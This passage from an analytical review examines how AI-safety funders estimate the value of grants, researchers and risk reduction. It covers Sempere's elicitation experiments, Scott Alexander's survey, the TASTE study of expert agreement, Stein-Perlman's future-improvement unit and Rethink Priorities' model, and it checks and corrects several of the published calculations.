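In September 2022, Sempere reported a more careful attempt in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. Six researchers, four of them from the earlier experiment, estimated the value of nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made to reduce risks from AI. This time Sempere defined value as the counterfactual value of the grant, judged with hindsight, and not the value of the project it paid for.

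The participants used two methods. One was the app, which now accepted ranges such as "1 to 10" as well as single numbers. The other was a tree of estimates, which compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. One participant also guessed that a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk by 0.03%, which is 3 basis points if it means percentage points.

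Five participants each evaluated nine grants with both methods. A participant's two 90% intervals for the same grant overlapped in only 26 of the 45 cases, which surprised Sempere. The number of overlaps per participant ranged from three to eight out of nine.

Well-calibrated 90% intervals would overlap more often than this. Each would miss the true value 10% of the time, so both would contain it, and therefore overlap, at least 80% of the time, or 36 times in 45. The participants were too confident when using at least one of the methods, or the methods led them to value different things.

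The participants then saw their two estimates side by side and gave a best guess. One participant's best guess assigned 71% of the total value to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times as much as to the second-highest grant. About a month after the initial estimates, the group discussed the grants for an hour and then gave new estimates.

After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. All six intervals for the Oxford grant overlapped, though one would have overlapped with almost anything, since it ran from 0.1 to 1,000 on a scale where the nine grants were meant to total about 100. Another ran from −16 to 54, which allows for the grant having done harm. Sempere had not planned for negative answers, and they badly disrupted the app's results because the app combined estimates with geometric means.

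It is hard to say how much the discussion changed the participants' views, because Sempere collected means before it and medians after it, and one participant only read the notes. The participants had also received a briefing that included Sempere's own opinions of the grants, which may have made their answers more similar even before the discussion.

The exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. At that rate, Sempere estimated, half to two full-time staff could value all 300 to 1,000 grants that the effective altruism community makes in a year. But for important decisions Sempere recommended modelling a grant's effects step by step, and gave an example for GovAI, the Oxford group. It used these guesses:

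- There is a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030.
- If so, there is a 30% chance that this happens in Britain.
- If it does, there is a 90% chance that DeepMind, then a London-based AI company, builds it.
- GovAI raises the chance that this goes well from 50% to 55%.

Sempere reported that GovAI reduces existential risk by 8.1 basis points, but the guesses behind that figure multiply to 16.2 basis points (0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00162). The published figure appears to include an extra factor of 50%. Sempere then replaced the guesses with ranges and reported an average of 52 basis points, but the printed ranges give about 5.2. So the ranges lower the estimate by a factor of three, whereas Sempere thought they raised it sixfold.

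GovAI still looks like good value. At $100 million per basis point, 5.2 basis points are worth $520 million, and the 2018 grant was for $429,770, though the estimate covers all of the group's work. The errors also support Sempere's case for step-by-step models, because readers can find and correct them. A participant who only says that one grant is worth 3.3 times another gives readers no calculation to check.

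### Storing ratios instead of totals

Similar items are usually easier to compare than items of different kinds. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which ran both of Sempere's experiments, later proposed a format that makes use of this in *Relative value functions* (2023). The format records each item's value relative to every other item, with a range for each ratio.

A reader's example has two conferences and two forum posts, which form six pairs. An estimator compares the two conferences fairly precisely, then does the same for the two posts. A single difficult comparison between a conference and a post links the two groups. If the estimator's preferences are consistent, the other three ratios follow by multiplication.

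Storing ratios keeps information that separate values lose. Suppose conference A is worth 10 to 1,000 forum posts, and conference B is worth 1.5 to 2 times as much as A. An estimator who records only each conference's value in posts would write 10 to 1,000 for A and about 17 to 1,700 for B. From these two ranges alone, B could be worth anything from a 59th of A to 170 times A. The stored ratio shows that B is better. Most of the uncertainty is about how many posts any conference is worth. It affects both conferences equally, so it cancels when a funder compares them.

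A funder comparing two experiments on deception detectors might have no idea whether detectors will prevent a catastrophe, but still be confident that one experiment is twice as informative as the other.

The format helps much less when a funder is choosing between a detector experiment and a mathematical proof, because that choice depends on the link between the two groups, which is the estimator's least certain judgement. If the link is wrong by a factor of 20, so is every comparison between an experiment and a proof. The multiplication also assumes that the estimator's judgements are consistent, and Yagudin's 400 and 33 were not.

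### Valuing everything in new researchers

The blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare a much wider range of goods. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports 61 responses, of which Alexander kept 50. Most of the other respondents had failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

Alexander used one additional technical alignment researcher from a training programme like MATS as the unit, rather than dollars, because a dollar means something different to people who manage different amounts of money. One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied this was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher, though individual answers varied widely.

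Readers worked out other conversion rates from the medians. The table puts some of them on one scale, using $125,000 per researcher.

| Good | Value in new researchers | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical policy worker | 0.7 | $87,500 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Good maker of explanatory videos | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Extraordinary policy worker | 15 | $1.9 million |
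| 5-point improvement in a large AI company's approach to safety | 20 | $2.5 million |
| 5-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 | $8.1 million |

These rates may not match what most respondents believed, because Alexander took the median for each good separately. Suppose three people value a journalist at 1, 2 and 9 researchers, respectively, and an academic at 4, 1 and 3. Two of the three value the journalist more, but the median is 2 for the journalist and 3 for the academic. Geometric means avoid part of this problem, since the ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios.

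The low value for government policy drew the strongest objection. One reader thought it absurd to value a 5-point improvement in American AI policy at only $8.1 million, when the US government can make binding rules for every leading AI company. Alexander mostly agreed, but noted that the best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seem to be influential. If $8 million could buy a 5-point improvement, it would be right to value the improvement at that amount.

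A deeper problem is that few people knew what 5 points meant. Another reader said that 32 good video makers would easily improve the government's competence by 5%, because its competence was close to zero. The reader warned that any clarification would "wildly swing" the estimate, but still leaned towards the video makers after seeing the survey's definition. Alexander conceded that the definition was poor. The descriptions of people were vague too. A reader familiar with MATS thought that researchers who fitted the survey's description of an extraordinary technical researcher could differ in impact by four orders of magnitude.

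The same reader pointed out that $100,000, Alexander's rounded value for a researcher, was four to five times what it cost MATS to add one participant. This ratio may overstate the case for expanding MATS, because Alexander had asked about a typical graduate, and the next person MATS admits may be weaker. Other organisations have also usually paid for part of that person's training.

The survey also fits badly with estimates made on other scales. In Jurkovic's logarithmic model, one more career in safety averts 49 microdooms. At Zhang's $100 million per basis point, or $1 million per microdoom, that career is worth $49 million, almost 400 times the survey's median. A funder can consistently accept any two of these three figures but not all three.

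There is some evidence that the respondents had real opinions, though these could still be wrong. A reader who analysed the data found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and that outreach and technical work formed similar clusters. Random answers would not produce this pattern. Alexander also found that separating policy specialists from technical ones, or giving more weight to trusted respondents, barely changed the results.

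### How often safety researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how much experts agree on the kind of choice that research funders face. They used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

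The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that the researchers agreed 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance, and that discussion and filtering for strong confidence raised this to 68%. But discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement fell slightly when researchers were less than strongly confident, and the rise from 59% to 68% when they were strongly confident could easily be chance, since it comes from only 76 comparisons before the discussion and 65 after.

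In each of the final test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with 77% of these preferences. That is encouraging for clear cases, but strongly confident judgements made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. A funder who can afford only one of two similar experiments will usually face a harder choice than these.

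The researchers may have needed more time. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion so quickly. Grantmakers usually take longer, so their agreement might be higher than 53%.

Asking AI models instead does not yet solve the problem. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tried, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 77% for the researchers. The other models were close to chance. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning effort, up from 48% at the lowest setting, but it fell well short of the researchers even at the highest.

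### What averaging and discussion can fix

Averaging works well if each expert's estimate is the true value plus independent noise. Suppose one expert's estimates are typically off by a factor of 10. The geometric mean of six estimates would typically be off by a factor of about 2.6 if their errors were independent, but about 5.8 if half of the variance came from an error that all six shared. With the same shared error, the average of a thousand experts' estimates would still be off by a factor of about 5.

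The experts in these studies seem likely to share errors, because Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and Alexander surveyed readers of one blog. If the experts all overrate technical research, their average will too. Moss's pooled model cannot detect this, because it assumes that the experts' views scatter around the true value. It would still produce a confidence interval if they scattered around a shared mistake.

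Sempere thought the exercise might either reduce noise or be a case of "garbage in, garbage out". On the evidence, averaging experts' answers probably removes careless mistakes, such as the four answers that made Leech look inconsistent, and it can identify very large differences that most experts see. There is much less reason to trust it to show whether one good experiment is worth two or twenty times as much as another.

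Discussion can correct some errors that averaging leaves in place. Baig and colleagues analysed their recordings and found that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, 6% because the text confused both researchers, and 9% because one researcher did not know about earlier work. A short conversation can fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new models, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. An hour of talking is unlikely to settle those, but a funder can learn from it which assumption to investigate.

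People may also agree after a discussion only because they deferred to whoever was most persuasive. Sempere considered the agreement after the grants discussion only weak evidence of accuracy, and suggested comparing the result with a separate group's estimates. Baig and colleagues did something close to this when they compared each researcher with the pair they had not spoken to. Two people who had only talked each other into the same mistake would not have scored better on that measure.

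A participant in Sempere's first experiment suggested discussing only the largest disagreements and then asking everyone to answer again. Keeping the original answers would let a funder see how much each person changed their mind, and perhaps distribute some of the money according to their views before the discussion. Doing so might also protect unusual projects, because research cited by another reader suggests that reviewers who share their opinions with each other give more weight to each other's criticism than praise.

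A stronger test would compare experts' judgements with what later happens. Baig and colleagues cite earlier studies that did this for research ideas, using citations, publication or experimental results as the outcome. A funder could ask experts to predict which detector will work before paying for the tests, then give more weight to those who predict well. This would show who is good at judging experiments, but not how many new researchers a working detector is worth.

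## Percentage gains in the value of the future

One way to compare a working detector with a new researcher is to estimate how much each would raise the expected value of the future. In March 2026 Zach Stein-Perlman proposed a unit for this. On its scale, 100 is the current expected value of everything, and 0 is what it would be if the Sun exploded now. A rise from 100 to 101 is a 1% future-improvement.

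The explosion would end all life on Earth but leave the rest of the universe as it is, so the scale measures only what life from Earth adds. Donors who disagree about how many people will ever live can still use the scale to compare two projects that affect the long-term future, because doubling the size of the future doubles both a project's gain and the total value, which leaves the percentage unchanged. But to compare either project with bed nets, they would have to decide how large the future is.

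Stein-Perlman measures cost-effectiveness in multiples of a 1% improvement to the future per $5 billion, so a project that achieves that improvement for $100 million scores 50x. The $5 billion figure is arbitrary, and Stein-Perlman chose it because it put many decent opportunities at convenient scores between 1x and 20x. A standard of $10 billion would double every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

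Multiples are also easier to average than prices. A donor who splits a sum equally between a 1x project and a 20x project gets 10.5x. Averaging the two projects' prices would overstate the cost of a given gain more than fivefold.

### Converting risk into future-improvement

Suppose there is a probability *P* that AI systems take control from humanity, and that such a takeover leaves a future of no value. If the future is worth *W* without a takeover, its expected value is (1 − *P*)*W*. Cutting *P* by one percentage point adds 0.01*W*, so the proportional gain is

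$$\frac{0.01W}{(1-P)W} = \frac{1\%}{1-P}$$

At *P* = 40%, one point is worth 1.67%. Removing the risk altogether would be worth 67%, which Stein-Perlman rounds to 70%.

| Probability of takeover | Value of one point less risk | Basis points equal to a 1% future-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11% | 90 |
| 20% | 1.25% | 80 |
| 40% | 1.67% | 60 |
| 60% | 2.5% | 40 |
| 80% | 5% | 20 |

A pessimist gives one point of risk reduction a higher score than an optimist does, even if both agree that it adds 0.01*W*. The pessimist expects the future to have less value, so the same gain is a larger percentage of that expected value. Scores from people with different values of *P* therefore need to be converted before they are combined in one list.

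The value of *P* can also change how projects rank. Suppose one project cuts the risk of takeover by half a percentage point and another makes every future without a takeover 1% better. The second project is worth 1% whatever the risk, while the first is worth 0.56% if the risk is 10% and 2.5% if it is 80%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore fund the second project, and someone who puts it at 80% should fund the first.

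If the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology is 2%, reducing it by one percentage point raises the value of the future by 1%/98%, or 1.02%. This is less than the 1.67% gain from reducing takeover risk by one point, because a world that escapes a pandemic still faces a 40% chance of takeover.

The formula changes if a takeover isn't worth zero. Let *t* be the value of a future after a takeover, as a fraction of *W*. One point less risk is then worth

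$$\frac{0.01(1-t)}{(1-P)+Pt}$$

With *P* at 40%, this is 1.4% if *t* is 0.1 and 2.0% if *t* is −0.1. Stein-Perlman thinks it is unclear whether a takeover would be better or worse than the Sun exploding, and credits the point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An AI with worthless goals might still do some good by bargaining with distant agents who have better goals. But it might occupy parts of space that alien civilisations would otherwise have put to good use. One reader doubted that aliens would do better, since they could also lose control to their own AI.

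In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) give a way to estimate the effect of aliens. They assume that aliens would use a fraction *A* of the resources within our reach if life from Earth did not, that the two sides would split those resources evenly if they met, and that both would use them equally well. If *A* is one half, *t* is −1/3 for an AI that spreads worthless structures through space, and a point of risk reduction is worth 2.9% instead of 1.67%.

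MacAskill and Trammell deal with this by moving the zero to a takeover by such an AI. One point is then worth 1.67% again, although nothing about the world has changed. Any percentage of the future's value depends on where the zero is set, so donors have to agree on it before they compare scores.

### The worked calculations

Stein-Perlman gives several illustrations and warns that some of the inputs are real beliefs and others are placeholders.

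| Project | Assumed gain | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's lower bound from 2020 | 100% | $200 trillion | 0.0025x |
| Zhang's bar | 0.018% | $100 million or $300 million | 0.9x or 0.3x |
| More money for AI safety nonprofits | 0.002% | $10 million | 1x |
| A political fund for AI safety | 0.05% | $50 million | 5x |
| Alex Bores's campaign for the US House | 0.015% | $1 million | 75x |

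Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved comes to $2 trillion per 1%, which is 400 times the $5 billion standard. The $200 trillion figure was a deliberately weak lower bound, so the low score doesn't mean the grants were poor.

For Zhang's bar, Stein-Perlman assumes an existential risk of 45%, so reducing the risk by one percentage point raises the value of the future by 1%/55% = 1.82%, and reducing it by one basis point raises the value by 0.0182%. At $100 million per basis point, a 1% gain costs $5.5 billion, which scores 0.9x. At $300 million, the score is 0.3x.

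Zhang set those prices in 2021, and Stein-Perlman suggests that a dollar donated then may have done as much good as four dollars at the start of 2026. That would lower the scores to about 0.23x and 0.08x. A donated dollar does less good when donors' wealth grows faster than the supply of good projects. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Berger runs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Only part of that money would go to AI safety, but the nonprofits in the table spend just $1 billion a year.

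Their score takes three steps:

1. A year of work by all AI safety nonprofits cuts the risk of takeover by 0.8 points and makes futures without a takeover 0.6% better. At *P* = 40%, that is 0.8 × 1.67% + 0.6%, or about 2%.
2. Raising their $1 billion budget by 1%, or $10 million, raises the value of their work by only 0.1%, because the best people and projects already have funding.
3. The extra $10 million therefore buys 0.1% of 2%, or 0.002%. This is 1% per $5 billion, or 1x.

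The nonprofits' average dollar scores 10x, since $1 billion buys 2%. The political fund's 5x is also an average, so the fund looks half as good as the nonprofits when averages are compared, but five times better when its average is compared with their marginal score. Stein-Perlman warns against mixing the two and says that average cost-effectiveness is generally 1.5 to 50 times marginal cost-effectiveness. By that rule, the fund's marginal score could be from 0.1x to 3.3x.

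The political estimates multiply fewer but bolder guesses. Bores's score is based on the guesses that a win would improve the whole future by 0.25% and that $1 million would raise the chance of winning by 6 percentage points. At *P* = 40%, that score, 75x, is equivalent to reducing risk at about $1.1 million per basis point. Sempere advised funders to pay enthusiastically for anything under about $5.4 million per basis point, so either the campaign was an extraordinary bargain or one of the two guesses was too high.

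Stein-Perlman's team uses the unit to advise donors. *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities* gives the team's minimum standards as roughly $3 billion per 1% for nonprofits and $700 million per 1% for political donations in the United States, or 1.7x and 7x. At a 40% risk, these equal $50 million and $12 million per basis point. The political standard is stricter because money that donors can legally give to campaigns is scarcer than money for nonprofits.

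If the team does its job well, a donor gains nothing by picking the highest-scoring project from its list. The team would find money for an outstanding project anyway, so the donor's gift frees someone else's money for a project near the minimum standard. One exception is campaigns where the law limits each donor to $7,000. Stein-Perlman says the team usually sets a fundraising target and stops recommending a campaign that reaches it. One small donor was still wary. A person apparently connected with the team had asked this donor to press someone else for a donation, and only afterwards said that the campaign had already raised so much that extra money mattered less.

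### What a researcher is worth in marginal dollars

If a year of the nonprofits' work is worth 2% and a marginal 1% costs $5 billion, the year is worth $10 billion of marginal donations. In a later comment, Stein-Perlman put the year's value at about $50 billion. On that estimate, a researcher responsible for one part in 5,000 of the work would be worth $10 million a year, compared with $2 million on the earlier figures.

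The difference could come from either input. If a year of work still improves the future by 2%, a marginal 1% now costs $25 billion, a score of 0.2x. If marginal money instead buys 1% for $3 billion, the team's standard for nonprofits, a year of work must improve the future by about 17%. That is equivalent to cutting the risk of takeover by 10 points every year, which is hard to believe because Sempere had ruled out even a 5-point cut from all the community's work so far. The first explanation is more plausible, since the projects the team recommends should be better than the field's typical marginal project.

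If the field spends $1 billion a year, one part in 5,000 of it costs $200,000, so the $10 million per researcher in Stein-Perlman's comment is 50 times that share of the spending. This is possible if good researchers are much scarcer than money. Stein-Perlman thinks an established researcher's marginal value is probably only slightly below an equal share of the total, whereas extra money has to go to weaker projects. The $10 million therefore doesn't apply to a typical newcomer, whom respondents to Scott Alexander's survey valued at about $125,000.

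The same researcher averts 1.6 microdooms a year (0.8 percentage points divided by 5,000). Sempere's medians imply that a person has averted 1.8 microdooms over their whole time in the field so far. The two estimates are within a factor of about five, which means that much of the disagreement about the dollar value of researchers is about what a marginal dollar can buy.

### Combining uncertain factors

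Each of these scores is calculated by multiplying guesses together. Stein-Perlman suggests a shortcut for working out how uncertain the product is. For each factor, the estimator chooses a number *q* so that the right value has a 50% chance of lying between the best guess divided by *q* and the best guess times *q*. If the best guess is 10 and *q* is 1.3, the interval runs from 7.7 to 13.

If the factors are independent and their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the product's uncertainty is

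$$Q = \exp\left(\sqrt{(\ln q_1)^2 + (\ln q_2)^2 + \dots + (\ln q_n)^2}\right)$$

Four factors that are each uncertain by 1.3 times give a product that is uncertain by 1.3<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.7 times. Multiplying the four uncertainties would give 2.9, but that is too high because some of the errors will probably cancel.

To compare two such projects, the estimator combines their uncertainties, which gives a factor of 1.7<sup>√2</sup>, or about 2.1. If one project looks 2.1 times as good as the other, there is a 75% chance that it is better. This is because the true ratio has a 50% chance of being between 1 and about 4.4 and a 25% chance of being higher. In the remaining 25% of cases, the ratio is below 1 and the other project is better.

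Independence is a strong assumption, because one optimistic person usually chooses all the factors, and their optimism can raise every one. If each pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5, the product is uncertain by 2.3 times instead of 1.7. With perfect correlation, it is uncertain by the full 2.9 times.

Errors that two projects share cancel when the projects are compared. For example, two of the four factors might be the same for both projects, such as the chance that an AI company acts on safety research and the value of a point of risk reduction. The ratio of their values is then uncertain by a factor of only 1.7, and a project that looks 2.1 times as good has an 83% chance of being better.

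An uncertainty of 1.3 times is also small for this subject. If each factor is uncertain by 3 times, the product is uncertain by 9 times, and one project has to look about 22 times as good as another before there is a 75% chance that it is better. Four of the scores in the table of worked calculations, from Zhang's 0.3x to the political fund's 5x, differ by at most 17 times, which is below that threshold.

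These intervals don't allow for the chance that careful thought would lead to the wrong answer, because Stein-Perlman defines the right value as the one the estimator would settle on after thinking for a long time. The method also can't represent a project that may do harm, because a product of positive factors is always positive.

### Surviving and flourishing

In Stein-Perlman's calculation for nonprofits, almost a third of the benefit comes from improving futures in which no takeover happens. Measuring only risk would leave out that share.

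Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that such improvements may matter as much as survival. The underlying model is

$$\text{expected value of the future} \approx S \times F$$

*S* is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future almost worthless. *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best future it could realistically achieve. MacAskill and Trammell define that best future as one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's expectations, and "almost worthless" as within 0.1 percentage points of zero on the same scale. Some AI takeovers would therefore count as survival, which they admit is unintuitive.

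MacAskill's illustrative values are 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, so the future's expected value is 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk, since either change is a 25% future-improvement.

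| *S* | *F* | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from the best possible futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

With Stein-Perlman's 40% risk of takeover and an *F* of 10%, the ratio is 13.5. Stein-Perlman appears to agree that the future could be much better, and estimates that making everyone perfectly thoughtful, wise, kind and cooperative would raise its value by 900%, though this estimate is unstable. Raising *F* from 10% to 100% is also a gain of 900%.

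These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which no project can do. MacAskill and Trammell therefore also consider how neglected and how tractable the two problems are. They guess that improving surviving futures is about 100 times larger in scale than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They treat the last two as cancelling, which should leave work on improving surviving futures about 100 times more valuable at the margin than work on survival. They conclude only that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable in value, a much weaker claim than their estimates imply.

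The caution is reasonable because the guess about tractability is the least supported. An AI company can pay for alignment research on its own, but governments would need to agree on rules about who may use resources in space or what rights digital minds should have. People may also resist changes that help the long-term future but leave them worse off. AI systems much more capable than today's could arrive before a new field has produced anything useful, or could later do the same work better.

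MacAskill and Trammell reply that research on AI takeover also looked intractable a decade ago, and that they themselves were sceptical of it. That changed because researchers clarified the problem and founded organisations that could employ people to work on it. This is a good reason to find out whether the same can happen again, but it isn't evidence that a particular project would raise *F* by even a tenth of a point.

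One of their proposals, which falls within alignment research, is to study which goals AI systems should have so that the future would still be good if people lost control of them. Suppose this work raised the value of a future after a takeover from zero to 0.1*W*. At *P* = 40%, the expected value of the future would rise from 0.6*W* to 0.64*W*, a gain of 6.7%. Cutting the risk of takeover by 4 percentage points would produce the same gain, but this work might not make a takeover any less likely.

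The model also shows why the conversion from risk may be wrong. The formula 1%/(1 − *P*) assumes that a world saved from catastrophe will be as good as the average surviving world. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average *F* is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the expected *F* of the world they saved is only 1.9%. With these numbers, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about 0.2%, so the formula's 1.25% is six times too high.

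The correlation could also run the other way. If powerful AI needs little computing power, it may arrive suddenly and be harder to control, but a civilisation that survived could do more good with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing than the argument about badly run worlds, though they call the matter debatable.

*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* suggests that preventing extinction soon mainly makes futures of modest value more likely, and that the effect fades so fast at higher values that it barely changes the chance of an astronomically good future. One reply is that if humanity deliberately went extinct, the expected value of the future would fall to zero, so the risk of extinction soon must affect the best futures too. This shows that the effect can't always be negligible, but not that a one-point reduction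 in risk makes every good future more likely in the same proportion, as the conversion formula requires.

### Unpublished conversions

Most of Stein-Perlman's real estimates rely on intermediate goals, such as better AI policy. Stein-Perlman has judged how much achieving each goal improves the future, but says these judgements can't be published. A reader objected that others then have to take the results on trust, and wanted more people to publish and compare such judgements because the researchers in Sempere's experiment had disagreed so widely.

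Stein-Perlman does not ask for that trust, and thinks most people are so bad at choosing these numbers that their mistakes would determine the ranking. Stein-Perlman claims to be good at it in many cases, and recommends knowing the subject well, putting numbers on everything for a while, and arguing with others until the large inconsistencies are gone. This may make the judgements consistent, but they can still be wrong. Checking them against results is also of little help, since Stein-Perlman says a past grant is often no easier to evaluate than a new application.

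The same reader pointed out that a common unit is most useful for choosing between very different kinds of project, where the calculations are also least convincing. The reader preferred the approach of the climate team at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. That team compares projects that share the same uncertainties, so it can often say which is better without converting their value into a universal unit.

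Stein-Perlman also recommends narrower comparisons where possible, such as which of two projects would improve AI policy more. Stein-Perlman still wants absolute scores, because a donor has to decide how much money should go to policy. Errors in the unpublished conversions don't cancel in that decision. If the estimated value of better policy is three times too high, every policy project looks three times better than it should compared with projects that work in other ways.

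## Rethink Priorities' model and research that may raise the risk

A bad conversion rate misstates a project's value. A separate problem is that some projects may make a catastrophe more likely. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that allows for this. The model estimates how much healthy life $1,000 buys through global health, animal welfare or existential risk reduction.

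### How the model represents a small AI project

Users enter a range for each input instead of a single number, and the program draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges. For each set, it randomly determines whether the project has an effect, whether that effect is good, and whether a catastrophe happens. The project prevents an extinction in some runs and causes one in others.

A reader of Hassan's career calculator reported these default settings for a small project on misaligned AI:

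- There is a 96.4% chance that the project has no effect.
- If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good.
- If the effect is bad, the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been.

The expected reduction in risk is

$$E = e\,[\,g\,b - (1-g)\,h\,]$$

where *e* is the chance of any effect, *g* is the chance that an effect is good, *b* is the size of the benefit and *h* is the size of the harm. If benefit and harm are both of size *m*, the project is worth 0.036 × (0.7 − 0.3) × *m* = 0.0144*m*. An estimator who ignored the harm would get 0.036 × 0.7 × *m* = 0.0252*m*, which is 75% too high. With the default harm of 0.3*m*, the value is 0.022*m*, so ignoring the harm matters much less. The value falls to zero when the harm is 7/3 as large as the benefit.

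The 96.4% scales the benefit and the harm equally, so it doesn't affect whether the project is better than doing nothing. That depends only on the 70% and on the relative sizes of the benefit and the harm.

Neither number comes from data. One of the model's makers advised users to put "very little trust" in the defaults, because the team had hoped to base them on evidence and expert opinion but could not agree on the values. Some also look odd. For example, the default chance of no effect is higher for a multibillion-dollar AI project (97.3%) than for the small one. A reader objected that a larger project should be more likely to have some effect, good or bad, and another of the makers agreed. Rethink Priorities has since built a cross-cause prioritisation model, which compares charitable funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support.

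When users of the 2023 model include the distant future, 150,000 runs are too few to show whether a risk project does good on average. The average swings between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next and settles only after billions of runs, because the program records a benefit only when the project prevents a disaster. A reader quoted the small project's default effect as a cut in risk of 1 to 55 microdooms, or millionths of a chance of catastrophe. Even at 55 microdooms, a project that always succeeded would prevent a catastrophe in only about eight of 150,000 runs.

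The model also draws every input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that a single missing correlation could reverse its results. Suppose humanity's future is equally likely to be small, with a value of 1, or large, with a value of 99. If a project has a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing equal harm in either case, it is worth (0.7 − 0.3) × 50 = 20. Now suppose the chance of doing good is 95% if the future is small but 45% if it is large. The average is still 70%, but the project is worth (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99) / 2 = −4.5. The chances could differ in this way if the technology that lets a civilisation spread through space also makes mistakes in safety research more dangerous.

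### A price quoted wrongly

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* quotes the defaults for the large AI project as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, or $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. These two figures do not agree. If the 0.6% means percentage points, it is 60 basis points, and each one costs $133 million to $333 million. At the published price per basis point, the same money would reduce risk by 5,000 basis points, or 50 percentage points.

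The 0.6% comes from a reader's comment on the model's launch post. Mistaking it for 60% would give $1.3 million to $3.3 million per basis point, so such a slip probably explains most of the error.

Even the corrected price may be too low. The large project has a 2.7% chance of having an effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good, so it succeeds 1.9% of the time. For the average reduction to be 0.6 percentage points, each success would have to remove about 32 points of risk. The 0.6% is more likely a proportional cut, since the model measures a project's effect as a proportional reduction in yearly risk. If existential risk is 10%, a proportional cut of 0.6% removes only 6 basis points, and each basis point would cost $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion. The reader's calculation also left out backfire, and including the default harm would raise either price by about 15%.

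### The threshold of 1.5 basis points per $1 billion

A donor can compare such prices with the cost-effectiveness of the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, presents a comparison by Laura Duffy, a colleague at Rethink Priorities, that counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. Duffy found that a project that cuts existential risk by 1.5 basis points per $1 billion is about ten times as cost-effective as the Foundation.

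A rough calculation reproduces this. If 8.5 billion people are alive at any time over the next 150 years, they will live a total of 1.275 trillion years. Reducing the chance of losing those years by 1.5 basis points saves an expected 191 million years, or 191 years for each $1,000 of the $1 billion. Duffy estimated that $1,000 given to the Foundation saves about 19 years of healthy life.

The threshold is equivalent to $667 million per basis point, and a project that costs ten times as much per basis point would do about as well as bed nets. According to Clatterbuck, researchers in surveys typically estimate that an effective project reduces risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. On Duffy's assumptions, projects in that range would be between two thirds and 67 times as good as bed nets. Rethink Priorities' large AI project meets the threshold if the 0.6% means percentage points, because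 it would then reduce risk by 3 to 7.5 basis points per $1 billion. If the 0.6% is a proportional cut in a 10% risk, the reduction is only 0.3 to 0.75 basis points per $1 billion, and the project falls short of the threshold.

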